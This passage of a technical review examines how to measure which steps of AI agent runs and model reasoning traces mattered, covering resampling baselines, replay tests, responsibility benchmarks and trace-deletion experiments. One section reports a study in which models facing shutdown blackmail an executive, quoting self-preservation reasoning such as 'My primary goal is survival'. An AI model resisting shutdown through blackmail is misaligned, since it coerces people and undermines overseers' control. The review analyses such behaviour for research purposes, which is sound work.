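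The ties come from the baseline. The average after redrawing step k and everything later is V(hₖ), the value of the history before that step, so the score is V(hₖ) − y. The agent's action at step k affects this score only through y, which is the same for all four steps.

The ties disappear if the tester also restores the original action and re-runs from there, as Haiyue Zhang does on ALFWorld. The average outcome is 0.95 after the original retrieval and 0.50 after a redrawn one, so the retrieval has an advantage of +0.45. The advantages of the four steps are 0, +0.45, 0 and +0.05. Mahale's proof is therefore an argument against using the recorded outcome as the baseline, but not against re-running with fresh randomness.

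### Replaying the run with its original luck

Mahale's own solution is to let the later steps reuse their original random numbers. Statisticians call this common random numbers, and it gives a second total effect:

TE_same(k) = E[y after redrawing step k, with the original random numbers later] − y

Redrawing step 0 or step 2 now changes nothing else, so both score exactly 0. When the tester redraws the retrieval, u₃ stays at 0.77 and the tool call follows the new retrieval. The outcome is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the retrieval scores −0.50.

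The third measure, the natural direct effect, keeps the later actions themselves as recorded:

DE(k) = E[y after redrawing step k, with all later actions unchanged] − y

With the tool call kept at 1, redrawing the retrieval gives an outcome of 1 or 0.5. The average is 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The remaining −0.25 of the retrieval's total effect passes through the tool call.

| Step | Fresh randomness | Original randomness | Later actions unchanged | Advantage |
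|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, inert | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | +0.45 |
| 2, inert | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

The signs in the last column are reversed because an advantage subtracts the average from the result of the original action.

With the original randomness, every inert step scores zero, but some other steps can too. If u₃ had been 0.95, the tool call would take the opposite value from the retrieval. A retrieval of 1 would give an outcome of 0.5 + 0, and a retrieval of 0 would give 0 + 0.5. Redrawing the retrieval changes both halves of the outcome, but the changes cancel, so the score is exactly zero even though the direct effect is still 0.25 in size.

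This happens whenever u₃ is at least 0.9, which is about one run in ten (9.7% of the 20,000 runs in Mahale's simulation). More re-runs don't help, because the measure's true value in these cases is zero. An exact zero requires the two paths to have equal weight, and Mahale found none at the five other values of w tested. Paths with unequal weights can still partly cancel. With w = 0.6 and a reversed tool call, the retrieval scores only −0.10.

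These zeros are harmless in training. When the retrieval is 1, the score averaged over the possible values of u₃ is 0.9 × (−0.50) + 0.1 × 0 = −0.45, which is the advantage with its sign reversed. But the zeros are a problem for someone who has only one run and wants to know whether a step acted in it.

Backups can produce zeros much more often than one run in ten. When random outcomes are kept the same as in the original run, the documentation query in variant B scores 0 in the nine runs out of ten where the backup would have worked, and −1 in the other.

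Any resampling test also gives zero credit to a step where the agent has only one option. Mahale set q to 1, so that the tool call always followed the retrieval. Redrawing the tool call then always returned the recorded action, so all three measures gave it exactly zero, although half the outcome still came through it. The share of redraws that change the action shows the problem, since it was 0 for the tool call and 0.505 for the retrieval.

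### The commitment rule on the same chain

Mahale also ran the point-of-commitment rule on 60 runs of the chain, and it selected the tool call in all of them. The total effect with the original randomness was largest for the retrieval in 52 of the 60. The formulas imply that the tool call reversed the retrieval in the other eight.

Mahale doesn't count these disagreements as errors. The commitment rule finds the last point at which a new decision could still change the outcome, which here is the tool call. The other measure finds the step whose own choice made the most difference. Someone deciding where to place a final safety check would want the first answer, while someone deciding which step to improve would probably want the second.

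However, sampling noise can make the rule fail in this chain. Redrawing the inert step 2 also redraws the tool call, so the two steps have the same true effect of −0.05. With 40 redraws per step and 95% bootstrap intervals, about a quarter of the time the interval for step 2 will exclude zero and the interval for the tool call will not. The rule will then wrongly select step 2. More redraws make this less likely, but a tester with a real agent wouldn't know how many were enough.

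### Keeping later actions unchanged

Measuring the direct effect resembles the freezing in the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, except that the tester freezes every later action. It has the same weakness, because the agent might never have taken those actions. The policy would have produced the recorded tool call with probability 0.9 if the redrawn retrieval matches the original, but only 0.1 if the retrieval changes.

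In Mahale's simulation, these figures were 0.899 and 0.097. Averaging them hides the problem, because the true average is ½ for any q. Raising q to 0.99 makes the tool call follow the retrieval more reliably and lowers the plausibility after a changed retrieval to 0.010. The test therefore becomes less realistic as an agent responds more consistently to its earlier steps.

In the chain, the retrieval also has a direct path to the outcome. Many agent steps, including both queries in the configuration example, have no such path, so their direct effect is zero unless the agent writes its answer again.

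The share of a step's effect that passes through later steps can't be read as a proportion when the direct effect and the effect through later steps have opposite signs. Mahale describes a retrieval that supports an approval directly but also leads a later check to raise a flag. In a modified chain, the direct effect is −0.10 and the total effect with the original randomness is +0.30, so the effect through later steps is +0.40, or 133% of the total.

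### Sharing luck between different texts

Reusing the original randomness in the chain means keeping one random number. But a language model samples many tokens per step, and after an edit the same random numbers may select different tokens.

Mahale measured how often two slightly different distributions give the same token, using artificial distributions with a total variation distance of 0.18. The best possible method gives the same token 82% of the time. A simpler method lists the tokens in a fixed order and uses one random number to select from both lists. It gave the same token 63% of the time with 32 tokens but only 0.4% of the time with 100,000, because a small change in one token's probability shifts the position of every token after it. Even at 82% per token, two texts would stay identical through ten such choices only 14% of the time.

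The model's computations may not repeat either. Mahale cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 completions of one prompt, with the randomness turned off, produced 80 different texts. The texts differed because the changing load on the server altered how the system grouped its calculations.

Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, share luck between runs of language-model search agents. They add a random bonus to the model's score for each token and choose the token with the highest total. Each bonus depends on the turn, line and position, so an edit that lengthens one turn doesn't change the bonuses in the next. They compared the credits with advantages estimated from 128 runs for each of 1,036 decisions. Among decisions with an advantage of at least 0.05 in either direction, the credits had the wrong sign 21.7% of the time with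 independent luck and 6.9% with shared luck. The reference advantages are also estimates, but 128 runs per decision is a fairly demanding check. The method needs tools that return the same result when the agent repeats a call.

Using the same random draws in the runs with and without an action can remove much of the noise from credit estimates. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) simulates a wildfire and credits each of eight firefighting agents with the burning that its treatment prevents in one step. A treatment can never increase burning, so true credit is never negative. With separate random draws, 46.9% of the estimated credits were negative, and the variance of the estimates was 934 times larger than with shared draws.

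Shared luck does not fix the redundancy problem, though. If two of these agents treat the same cells the same way, each gets zero credit, just as each query does in variant A. The credit was still useful for training. The average burn score, which measures how much of the map burned and for how long, was 20.9% with this credit and 26.6% when all agents received the same reward.

### Checking production before dependence

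None of these measures tests whether a step's result reached the outcome. Audita (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for investigating accidents involving robots, software agents and human supervisors, checks this first, using only the record. In Hall's terms, it tests for production before dependence. Each message carries its author's signature, citations of the earlier messages it acts on, and the physical or digital effect it should have. Audita keeps a command only if a chain of these citations connects it to the accident and the record confirms each effect along the way. It assigns every other command zero responsibility without running a counterfactual.

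Audita grades the surviving commands with the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. If a cause consists of |X| variables and the test freezes |W| others, each member of the cause gets

1 / (|X| + |W|)

If each of two commands was enough to cause the accident, each gets a grade of ½. A participant's responsibility is the highest grade among its messages. Audita then replays the incident without the proposed cause and reports the cause only if the accident becomes less likely. Finally, it checks who broke a registered duty, because someone can contribute to an accident while following every rule.

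Du and Chen test this on CulpaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,000 simulated incidents with planted responsibility. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the reported and planted values, and these are averages over 300 incidents of each kind:

| Method | Overdetermined | Preempted | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audita without duties | 0.667 | 0 | 0.5 |
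| Removing one command at a time | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.833 | 0.095 | 0.667 |
| Language model judging the whole log | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the overdetermined incidents, two participants each order a robot to speed up, and either order would have caused the collision. Removing one order at a time gives each participant 0 credit when each deserves ½, so the error is 1. In the omission incidents, a supervisor fails to send a required halt after a sensor detects a person. Because a tester can't delete a message that nobody sent, Audita represents each missing required message as a variable and tests it by inserting the halt that the supervisor's rules call for.

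Much of Audita's success comes from the duty check. CulpaBench also includes two other kinds of incident, and without the duty check Audita beats one-at-a-time removal only on overdetermined incidents. On the other four kinds, the errors are identical. A coding or search agent usually has no register of duties for each step, so a tester could not expect the full system's results on such an agent.

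The preempted incidents in CulpaBench are also easier than variants B and C. In these incidents, a supervisor stops a hazardous command, and a later command causes the accident. Removing the later command prevents the accident, because no backup would cause it instead. Passing this test shows that a method can avoid blaming the stopped command, but not that it can find a cause hidden by a backup.

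Du and Chen prove that freezing is unnecessary in all these incidents, because once the production check is complete, an extra message never makes a later event less likely. Variant B does not meet that condition, because a successful documentation query prevents the code query. If the replay let the agent query the code, the agent would usually still reach the right answer without the documentation, and Audita would not report the documentation query as a cause.

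In variant C, the production check would correctly discard the code query if the answer cited only the documentation. The check depends on the agent citing what it used, and a language model could cite both results or the wrong one. CulpaBench includes a physical version of this problem, with pairs of incidents that have identical transcripts. In one incident of each pair, a lock stopped the second command from moving the machine. Any method that reads only the transcript must get one of the two wrong. Audita can distinguish them because its record also contains the physical effects, but ordinary agent trajectories have no comparable entry.

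Audita assumes that the record contains all communication, that nobody has stolen a signing key, and that the tester can repeat the incident exactly. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility but did not wrongly blame any agent as a result. Exact replay requires fixed model weights and one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. With a hosted model, the tester gets only a statistical estimate. On 184 recorded failures that nobody could re-run, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language-model judges.

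### From planted causes to real agents

An error of zero on a planted system means that the program agrees with the definition behind the answer key, which is a useful check on the code. Du and Chen wrote separate programs for Audita and for the answer key, and comparing them showed that the production check was wrongly discarding halt commands even when a halt's timing had contributed to an accident. But both programs used the same definition of responsibility, so their agreement can't show that the definition is right. A key based on the last point of commitment would mark the retrieval in Mahale's chain as wrong, and a key based on the largest effect with the original randomness would usually mark the tool call as wrong.

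Designers also choose how many duplicates and backups a planted system contains. Du and Chen based CulpaBench on 42 public records of robot accidents, none of which was overdetermined. When several things had gone wrong, the accident would not have happened without every one of them. They took the overdetermined incidents from legal and philosophical writing instead. Language-model agents may well produce overdetermined outcomes, because they can easily repeat a search, but a planted system can't be used to measure how often they do.

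The policies in these systems are simple too. Each choice in Mahale's chain is a coin flip or a noisy copy of an earlier choice, so the exact effects fit in a short table. Mahale also planned to compare causal scores on a live system with signals that monitoring tools already record, such as a step's duration and output length. No suitable system was available, so Mahale published the plan without results.

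Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator lies between the two, because it allows exact replay but has no planted answer. Neural networks trained to predict the team's total reward explained more than 90% of its variation, yet the credits they gave to individual actions were at least nine times too large. Replay was precise enough to expose that error. But even when Moghaddasi replayed every action 256 times, there was too much noise to reliably rank the 20 actions open to an agent at a given moment.

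## Experiments that delete or rewrite steps in model traces

Researchers edit the traces of language models to find out how often real agents repeat their own work or recover from a missing step. A trace is either the reasoning a model writes before its answer or the record of an agent's run.

All the edits in this section change text and leave the environment alone. Reasoning exists only as text, so deleting the text removes the whole step. But deleting a tool call's output from the agent's context (the text the model reads before choosing its next action) removes only the record of the call, and any file the call changed stays changed.

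### Deleting steps from written solutions

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* deletes one step of a written solution, keeps the later steps unchanged and obtains a new final answer from the remaining text. Four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions to 60 grade-school problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500. Between 0% and 8.9% of the deletions changed the answer, depending on the model and the benchmark. On MATH-500 overall, 80 of 8,507 deletions (0.9%) changed it.

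This doesn't mean that a model could leave out the other 99.1%. Suppose a solution calculates that a train travels 120 kilometres, uses the 120 in the next step, and later repeats the calculation as a check. Deleting only the first calculation changes nothing, because the copied next step still contains the number, which the model took from the deleted calculation. Deleting only the check changes nothing either. But if the tester deletes every step that mentions 120, the model has to work the number out again or guess. Deleting steps one at a time shows that each is dispensable while all the others stay, as with the two queries in variant A, but it can't show that they are dispensable together.

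The paper also reports a test that removes many steps at once. The tester cuts a correct solution off after its first k steps and makes the model answer immediately. If k\* is the smallest k that gives the right answer and N is the number of steps, the redundancy of the solution is

ρ = 1 − k\* / N

If the first two steps of a 20-step solution are enough, its redundancy is 90%. Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across the eight combinations of model and benchmark, and from 46% to 85% on the hardest MATH-500 problems. In six of the eight combinations, at least half of the solutions needed only their first step.

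So a model can often do without a long block of closing steps if it keeps the opening. The ending alone can also be enough. On 120 MATH-500 solutions by QwQ-32B, the last 5% of the steps was always enough to recover the answer, which is unsurprising because solutions usually end by stating it. When the opening and the ending are each sufficient, deleting either one makes it look useless, and a test that keeps only one of them can't show that both are sufficient.

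The test always kept at least the first step, so it does not show how often the models would have answered correctly with no reasoning. A first step that only restates the problem would look sufficient if the model could solve the problem while writing its answer. The procedure also tries every length and takes the first success, so a long solution has many chances to reach the correct answer by luck. However, one number-theory problem needed all 45 steps of its solution.

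Measured redundancy depends on which model reads the solution. When GPT-4o-mini had to answer from the same openings, average redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%. For Qwen3's solutions to MATH-500 problems, it fell from 91% to 31%. The paper suggests that Qwen3 is especially good at extracting answers from its own style of reasoning. Alternatively, Qwen3 may solve more of the problem by itself once it has to answer.

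The tester also needs to know the correct answer to find k\*, and a model doesn't know it while it is reasoning. One simple rule stopped DeepSeek-R1 when two successive steps ended on the same number. On MATH-500, this rule cut the word count by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%.

The paper attributes the surplus to rewards that ignore length. In its mathematical model, a problem takes K successful moves, each attempt at a move succeeds with probability p, and a correct answer earns the same reward however long it took. The paper's theorem that no policy with a finite average length is optimal fails if the policy can tell whether an attempt has worked. Such a policy can keep trying until it has made K successful moves and then stop, which always succeeds and takes only K/p attempts on average. The theorem holds if the policy can't tell. Extra attempts then raise the chance of success,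 so a step that looks redundant afterwards may still have been worth taking.

### Deleting what an agent has already read

An agent that loses information can often retrieve it. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) studied this with two programming agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with hidden tests. Mini-SWE-agent has only a command line, while Trae agent also has a file viewer and an editor. Both used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

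The researchers deleted old reasoning, old tool outputs or both from the agent's context, then let the agent continue live. They tested 21 combinations of kind and amount of deletion, each with two timings, for a total of 42 configurations. Including unedited runs for comparison, the experiment had 9,400 runs. Under delayed deletion, the agent always kept its two most recent turns. Under immediate deletion, the text was removed before the agent's next turn, so the agent never saw the deleted tool outputs.

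Each timing produced 42 evaluations, one for each combination of setting and agent. With the delay, 5 of the 42 showed a statistically significant loss of solved tasks, compared with 19 without it. The other evaluations may still have lost some solved tasks, because with 100 tasks, a drop from 74.6 solved to 70 was too small to be statistically significant.

The researchers deleted whole outputs or whole turns from Trae agent's runs. Without deletion, the agent solved 74.6 tasks on average, and its median run took 42.5 turns.

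| Deleted text | Timing | Tasks solved | Median run length | Re-fetch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of tool outputs | Delayed | 72 | +19% | 2.1 × baseline |
| All tool outputs | Delayed | 70 | +73% | 4.6 × baseline |
| All outputs and reasoning | Delayed | 43 | 200-turn limit | 7.5 × baseline |
| Half of tool outputs | Immediate | 73 | +111% | 3.1 × baseline |
| All tool outputs | Immediate | 0 | 200-turn limit | 5.4 × baseline |
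| All outputs and reasoning | Immediate | 0 | 200-turn limit | 10.6 × baseline |

A re-fetch is a file read in which at least 80% of the distinct lines had already appeared in an earlier read. In unedited runs, 9 of every 100 reads by Trae agent were re-fetches. When the agent lost all its old tool outputs after the delay, its re-fetch rate rose 4.6-fold and its median run became 73% longer, but it solved only about five fewer tasks. This looks like the preemption in variant B. The agent could read the file again as a backup, so the success rate reflects little of what the deleted text had contributed.

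When the researchers deleted a quarter of the tool outputs after the delay, Trae agent later re-fetched 28% of the deleted file reads and 9% of the kept ones. The 9% matches the rate in unedited runs. The researchers chose which outputs to delete at random, so the deletions very probably caused the extra reading.

In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing on a smaller scale. They continued an agent's run from the point where it had just hit an error. When the error message was visible, the agent went straight to editing the code in all nine continuations. When the message was hidden, the agent first ran another command and got the same error again in all nine.

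Immediate deletion also disables the backup, because the agent can read the file again but the new output is deleted before the agent sees it. When all tool outputs were deleted this way, Trae agent solved no tasks. Mini-SWE-agent solved 14, perhaps from the problem descriptions alone or from fixes memorized during training.

The highest re-fetch rates in the table therefore don't show successful recovery. Trae agent solved 43 tasks at 7.5 times the baseline rate but none at 10.6 times, where it requested the same directory listing until it ran out of turns. The middle of the range is better evidence for working backups, because the agent re-fetched more there than at baseline and still solved nearly as many tasks.

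Backups aren't the whole explanation either, because Trae agent never re-fetched 72% of the deleted file reads in the example above. Some of those reads were presumably useless, but the agent had already used others before they were deleted. In unedited runs, 68% of Mini-SWE-agent's edits and 40% of Trae agent's came within two turns of the agent's last read of the file. Deleting a read's output after two turns can't undo an edit the agent has already made with it.

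Agents also seem to have replaced deleted reasoning by working some things out again instead of looking them up. When only reasoning was deleted, their new reasoning became about twice as long per turn if the deletion was delayed, and up to five times as long if it was immediate. The delayed deletion did not significantly reduce the number of tasks solved or lengthen the runs, although it removed much less text than deleting tool outputs did.

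The success rate also leaves out the money spent on running the model. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge less for text the model has just processed, and changing an old turn forfeits this discount for everything after it. Under such pricing, the estimated cost rose in all 42 delayed evaluations, significantly in 26 of them. If the reward had included cost, these deletions would have had a clear effect.

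Performance also depended on what the researchers left in place of the deleted text. When they immediately replaced half of the tool outputs with a short note about the deletion, Trae agent solved 73 tasks. When they instead removed a random half of the words and symbols from every output, it solved only 29, although the two methods delete about the same amount of text. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues found that in some runs the agent mistook the fragments for damaged files and tried to repair them. With the fragments, 67 of the 100 runs got stuck repeating the same tool call, compared with 8 when the agent got a note. Some of the lost performance therefore came from the odd appearance of the text rather than the missing information.

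### Small deletions and the length of the run

A small deletion can also change how long the whole run lasts. Wang and colleagues tested this on WorkBuddyBench, a benchmark of programming, office, security and web tasks. They deleted only past reasoning, kept every action and observation, and let the agent continue live. On 80 tasks, they compared several amounts of random deletion with an unedited agent:

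| Past reasoning deleted | Reduction in total text read by the model |
|---|---|
| 5% | 54% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 40% | 51% |
| All | 64% |

The savings are far larger than the deletions and don't grow steadily with them. Deleting a sentence means the model no longer rereads it at each later step, and can also change the agent's next tool call and then every step after it. If the agent finishes sooner as a result, the savings include whole turns. Wang and colleagues call this trajectory amplification.

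The exact numbers are uncertain because Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs for these comparisons, so chance may explain some of the differences. A few very long runs in the unedited set could also account for much of the apparent saving. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues used the same language model and found much smaller changes. When they immediately deleted a quarter of the reasoning, median run length rose by 6% for one agent and fell by 7% for the other. However, their tasks were different, and a median is less sensitive to a few extreme runs than a total is.

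Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the reasoning separately and together, starting each time from the same half-finished office task. The score was 0.872 both with all past reasoning and with only the latest part. It fell to 0.760 without the latest part and to 0.675 without any past reasoning. The earlier reasoning added nothing to the score when the latest part was present, but added 0.085 when it was absent. Partial duplicates produce this pattern, which joint removal can reveal. However, in another of their experiments with the same full-history score, deleting all reasoning gave 0.815 instead of 0.675, so a difference of 0.085 may well be noise.

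They found clearer signs that it matters where the agent has stored a result. They checked whether an agent that had reached a plan or conclusion later reasoned about the same thing again or changed its plan. This happened 67% of the time when the result existed only in the agent's reasoning, and 36% of the time when a file, code or a tool output also contained it. In one case where the relevant code was already in a file, clearing the reasoning left the score unchanged at 0.759, but the agent then wrote two and a half times as much new reasoning, so the score did not reflect the full effect.

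### What annotators call redundant

Experts can also read a run and mark the steps it didn't need. *Redundant or Necessary?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RedundancyBench, a benchmark of such judgements on 200 successful runs by a customer-service agent, with more than 8,000 steps in total. The researchers also inserted some artificial redundant steps, because the agent's limited tools restricted the kinds that occurred naturally.

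By their formal definition, a step is redundant if the task still succeeds when that step is gone and all the others stay the same. The labels, however, come from reading. Simple rules first flagged repeated calls, error messages and calls outside a reference list of correct actions. Six experts then checked and corrected the flags, which took about an hour per run. They used four categories:

- a tool call that failed by accident, for example because of a network fault
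- an exact repeat of an earlier call with the same result
- a call that was irrelevant or could not work
- an exploratory call that did not contribute directly to the goal, such as looking up flight FA-1002 when the customer wanted to cancel FA-1003.

These labels can differ from ablation results in both directions. If an agent makes the same query twice, the annotators mark only the second as redundant, whereas removing either one alone has no effect. The annotators count looking up FA-1003 before cancelling it as necessary, but under the formal definition it is redundant, like any other step that only gathers information.

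The labels can also hide a step's real effect. The agent may not have known which flight was the right one, and without the query about FA-1002 it might have cancelled the wrong booking, even though the query looks useless to someone who knows how the run ended. A failed call may return an error message that leads the agent to the correct call. Removing such steps could change the outcome of a re-run, even though they contributed nothing directly.

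Hu and colleagues then asked language models to find the redundant steps. They gave the models either one step, a step with its six neighbours, or the whole run. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged steps that are redundant with the share of redundant steps that are flagged. The best average they report is 24.88%, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro when given the neighbouring steps.

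That figure may slightly understate the best detector. For most models, the reported average equals the mean of the scores in the three kinds of customer service, but for GPT-5.4 it doesn't. That mean would be 28.8% for GPT-5.4 when it is given the whole run. The F1 score is also undefined for a run with no redundant steps. If such runs count as zero, even a perfect detector would score below 100%.

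The models still did poorly. In one of the three areas, GPT-4o scored 24.37% when it had both the whole run and the reference list of correct actions. The score shows that GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators about which steps were redundant, but not how well it would predict the result of removing a step, because the benchmark doesn't include those results.

### Text the model would have written

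Several of these studies replace the missing text with something unusual. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tests how much it matters whether the model could have written the replacement itself. In the paper's main scenario, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Some models then blackmail the executive.

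The researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that might discourage this, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical concern. The model then wrote everything after it afresh. For on-policy sentences, they sampled many continuations from the model at that exact point and kept the ones with the intended meaning. For comparison, they used handwritten sentences, sentences by other models, and sentences that the same model had written in other contexts. They also ran the test on a whistleblowing scenario and on mathematics problems. The table shows how often the model simply carried on as if the sentence were not there:

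| Inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the model at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| From the same model in another context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |

In the blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, the model ignored on-policy sentences least often. It ignored sentences it had written in another context much more often, so a replacement has to fit the history before it, even when the same model wrote it.

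The effect on the final decision was larger still. Some on-policy sentences eliminated blackmail, while the other three types of sentence mostly changed its rate very little. An unrealistic replacement can therefore make a step look less important than it is. In the worked decision, blank messages instead made every action look better. Chen and colleagues' first proposition doesn't show whether an unusual message will raise or lower the measured effect.

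The comparison also mixes how plausible a sentence is with what it says. One on-policy sentence, "However, that's speculative", refers directly to the plan that the model had just proposed. A general "But I'm not sure" is vaguer and easier to pass over, whatever its source. In blackmail runs, on-policy insertions changed the model's immediate plan only slightly more often than the others, at 67.4% compared with 62.0% to 64.7%.

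The order reversed on mathematics problems, where the model ignored on-policy sentences most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction to a calculation depends less on context than a change of strategy does. A handwritten sentence such as "let me check this step" makes sense almost anywhere in a solution. The results don't support a general rule that on-policy text has larger effects.

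### Recovering from bad edits

A larger experiment found that models usually get back to the right answer even after strange edits to their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine models at five points in each solution. They used seven kinds of edit, including a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of the reasoning so far. They discarded the rest of the solution and had the model continue from each edited version eight times.

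In most cases, a majority of the eight continuations reached the right answer. When the model read a paragraph about American slavery in the middle of a number problem, for example, it wrote that the text was off topic and went back to the problem. The results probably differ from those in the blackmail scenario partly because a mathematics problem stays in the prompt and has one right answer, so a model can always start again. A model deciding whether to send a threatening email has no such problem to return to.

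Recovering from the Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning by 53% to 665%, depending on the model. As with the programming agents, a test that recorded only the final answer would have missed most of this effect.

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, although it kept the meaning of the original. For several models it also shortened the reasoning by about 60%. This is probably because the paraphrases removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", and the models then continued in the same confident style. About 15% of sentences normally expressed doubt, compared with about 8% after a paraphrase. A replacement can therefore have an effect through its style even when its content is the same. Adding the word "Wait" after an edit often helped. When the edit was the start of unrelated reasoning early in a logic problem, adding "Wait" raised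 by about 20 percentage points the share of problems in which most continuations were correct.

Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved. This makes recovery look easier than it might on other problems, because a model that can solve a problem from scratch can often do so again after a step is edited. They also measured length against the original solution instead of an unedited restart, which might make recovery look longer than it is. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote more than 300% extra after every kind of edit, even when the edit was a correct next step. This suggests that restarting the solution caused much of the increase. A placebo restart, like the one Canale and Soulis use, would have shown how much.

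Recovery depends heavily on which model continues the solution. When the smallest model's solutions were edited 30% of the way through, that model still finished 65% of problems correctly. The much larger QwQ-32B finished 97% correctly when it continued from the same edited text.

### Ideas that come back

When a tester removes a sentence and the model continues, the same idea often turns up again a few lines later. The first removal then seems to have no effect. Macar and colleagues measure this with a resilience score:

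1. Redraw the target sentence and everything after it from the model.
2. Find the new sentence that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is similar enough, move to that sentence, add one to the score and redraw from there.
4. Stop when the idea no longer appears or after a fixed number of rounds.

A high resilience score means the policy has many backups for the sentence. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience and usually disappeared after about one to four rounds. The score depends on a numerical similarity measure, so it can miss an idea that returns in different words or that influences the model without appearing in the text.

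Macar and colleagues also compare how much two kinds of removal change the outcome. Let A be the outcome, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The basic importance of a sentence is

D[p(A | this sentence replaced by a different idea) ‖ p(A | sentence present)]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The second version uses only runs in which the idea never returns:

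D[p(A | idea absent from here to the end) ‖ p(A | sentence present)]

The basic measure gave all types of sentence similar importance. On the second measure, planning sentences stood out, and self-preservation sentences scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. Macar and colleagues conclude that plans drive the blackmail and that the self-preservation sentences are mostly rationalisations.

Backups would produce this pattern, but so could selection. The tester can't know whether an idea will return until the model has finished writing, and by then it has also made its decision. Keeping only the runs without the idea may select runs in which the model decided against blackmail for some other reason.

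For example, suppose the model blackmails the executive in half of all runs, whether or not the tester removes a certain planning sentence. Removing it has no effect, and the basic importance is 0. But a model that is about to send a threat will normally plan the email, so suppose that the plan returns in 90% of the blackmail runs and only 10% of the others. Out of 100 runs, the plan stays away in 5 that end in blackmail and 45 that don't. Among these 50 runs, the rate of blackmail is 10%, and the second measure is

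0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

The sentence now looks important, although it had no effect in this example. The bias also differs between types of sentence. A blackmail email is harder to write without a plan than without a mention of survival, so the bias alone will tend to give planning sentences higher scores. The near-zero score for self-preservation is more convincing, since selection would usually raise a score.

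Importance is also hard to measure for highly resilient ideas because few runs remain without them. Two small samples from the same distribution will differ by chance, and that difference raises the divergence used to measure importance.

Keeping only the runs in which the idea never returns makes the sample less representative. A tester could reduce this selection by keeping every run and redrawing only the sentence in which the idea returns, as often as necessary. Runs that lead back to the plan then stay in the sample, along with whatever the model had decided before that sentence. The resilience procedure already does much of this redrawing. But if the model almost always plans before it blackmails, blocking every backup this way produces blackmail runs without any plan. The policy would hardly ever generate such runs by itself, so they are less realistic.

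## Replay tests in working agent environments

A replay test changes the environment as well as the trace, unlike a trace edit. The tester restores the environment to its state just before a decision, executes a different action and lets the agent finish the run. For example, if an agent in a simulated kitchen opened the fridge, the tester can open a cupboard instead, and the agent continues after seeing what is inside.

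The tester still has to choose the replacement action and a baseline for the result. Haiyue Zhang's audit on ALFWorld compares each action's result with the average result of four others the agent proposed. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) look for any correction that turns a failed run into a success. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare each action with one alternative, chosen without looking at that action.

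These choices can give three different results for the same step. Suppose the recorded action leads to success 20% of the time. One of four alternatives succeeds 80% of the time, and the other three never succeed. The alternatives average 20%, so the step scores 0 in Zhang's test. If one of the corrections in Bonagiri and colleagues' test is the 80% action, the step will usually count as responsible for the failure. Suppose also that the agent takes the recorded action half the time, the good alternative 35% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If the alternatives in Meng and colleagues' test follow these probabilities, their average success rate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.38, and the recorded action scores 0.20 − 0.38 = −0.18.

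### Four alternatives for each action

Zhang's contrast is the success rate after the agent's own action minus the average success rate after four alternatives, all different from the original action. The agent is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each alternative counts equally, however rarely the agent would choose it, so the baseline is the plain mean from the worked decision, not the policy average.

The current version of the audit covers 172 decisions, four from each of 43 runs. Zhang continued the run 16 times from each of the five actions, then repeated the whole collection with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations. The two collections, or banks, test the same decisions and actions, so any disagreement between them is sampling noise. The table compares contrasts from part or all of one bank with those from the full second bank:

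| Continuations per action | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Average absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures how well their rankings agree. Adding continuations raised the Pearson correlation much more than the Spearman correlation. A likely reason is that a few decisions had large effects that showed up in both banks, while most had effects near zero, so chance determined their order. A few large values can dominate a Pearson correlation, but a Spearman correlation gives each decision the same weight.

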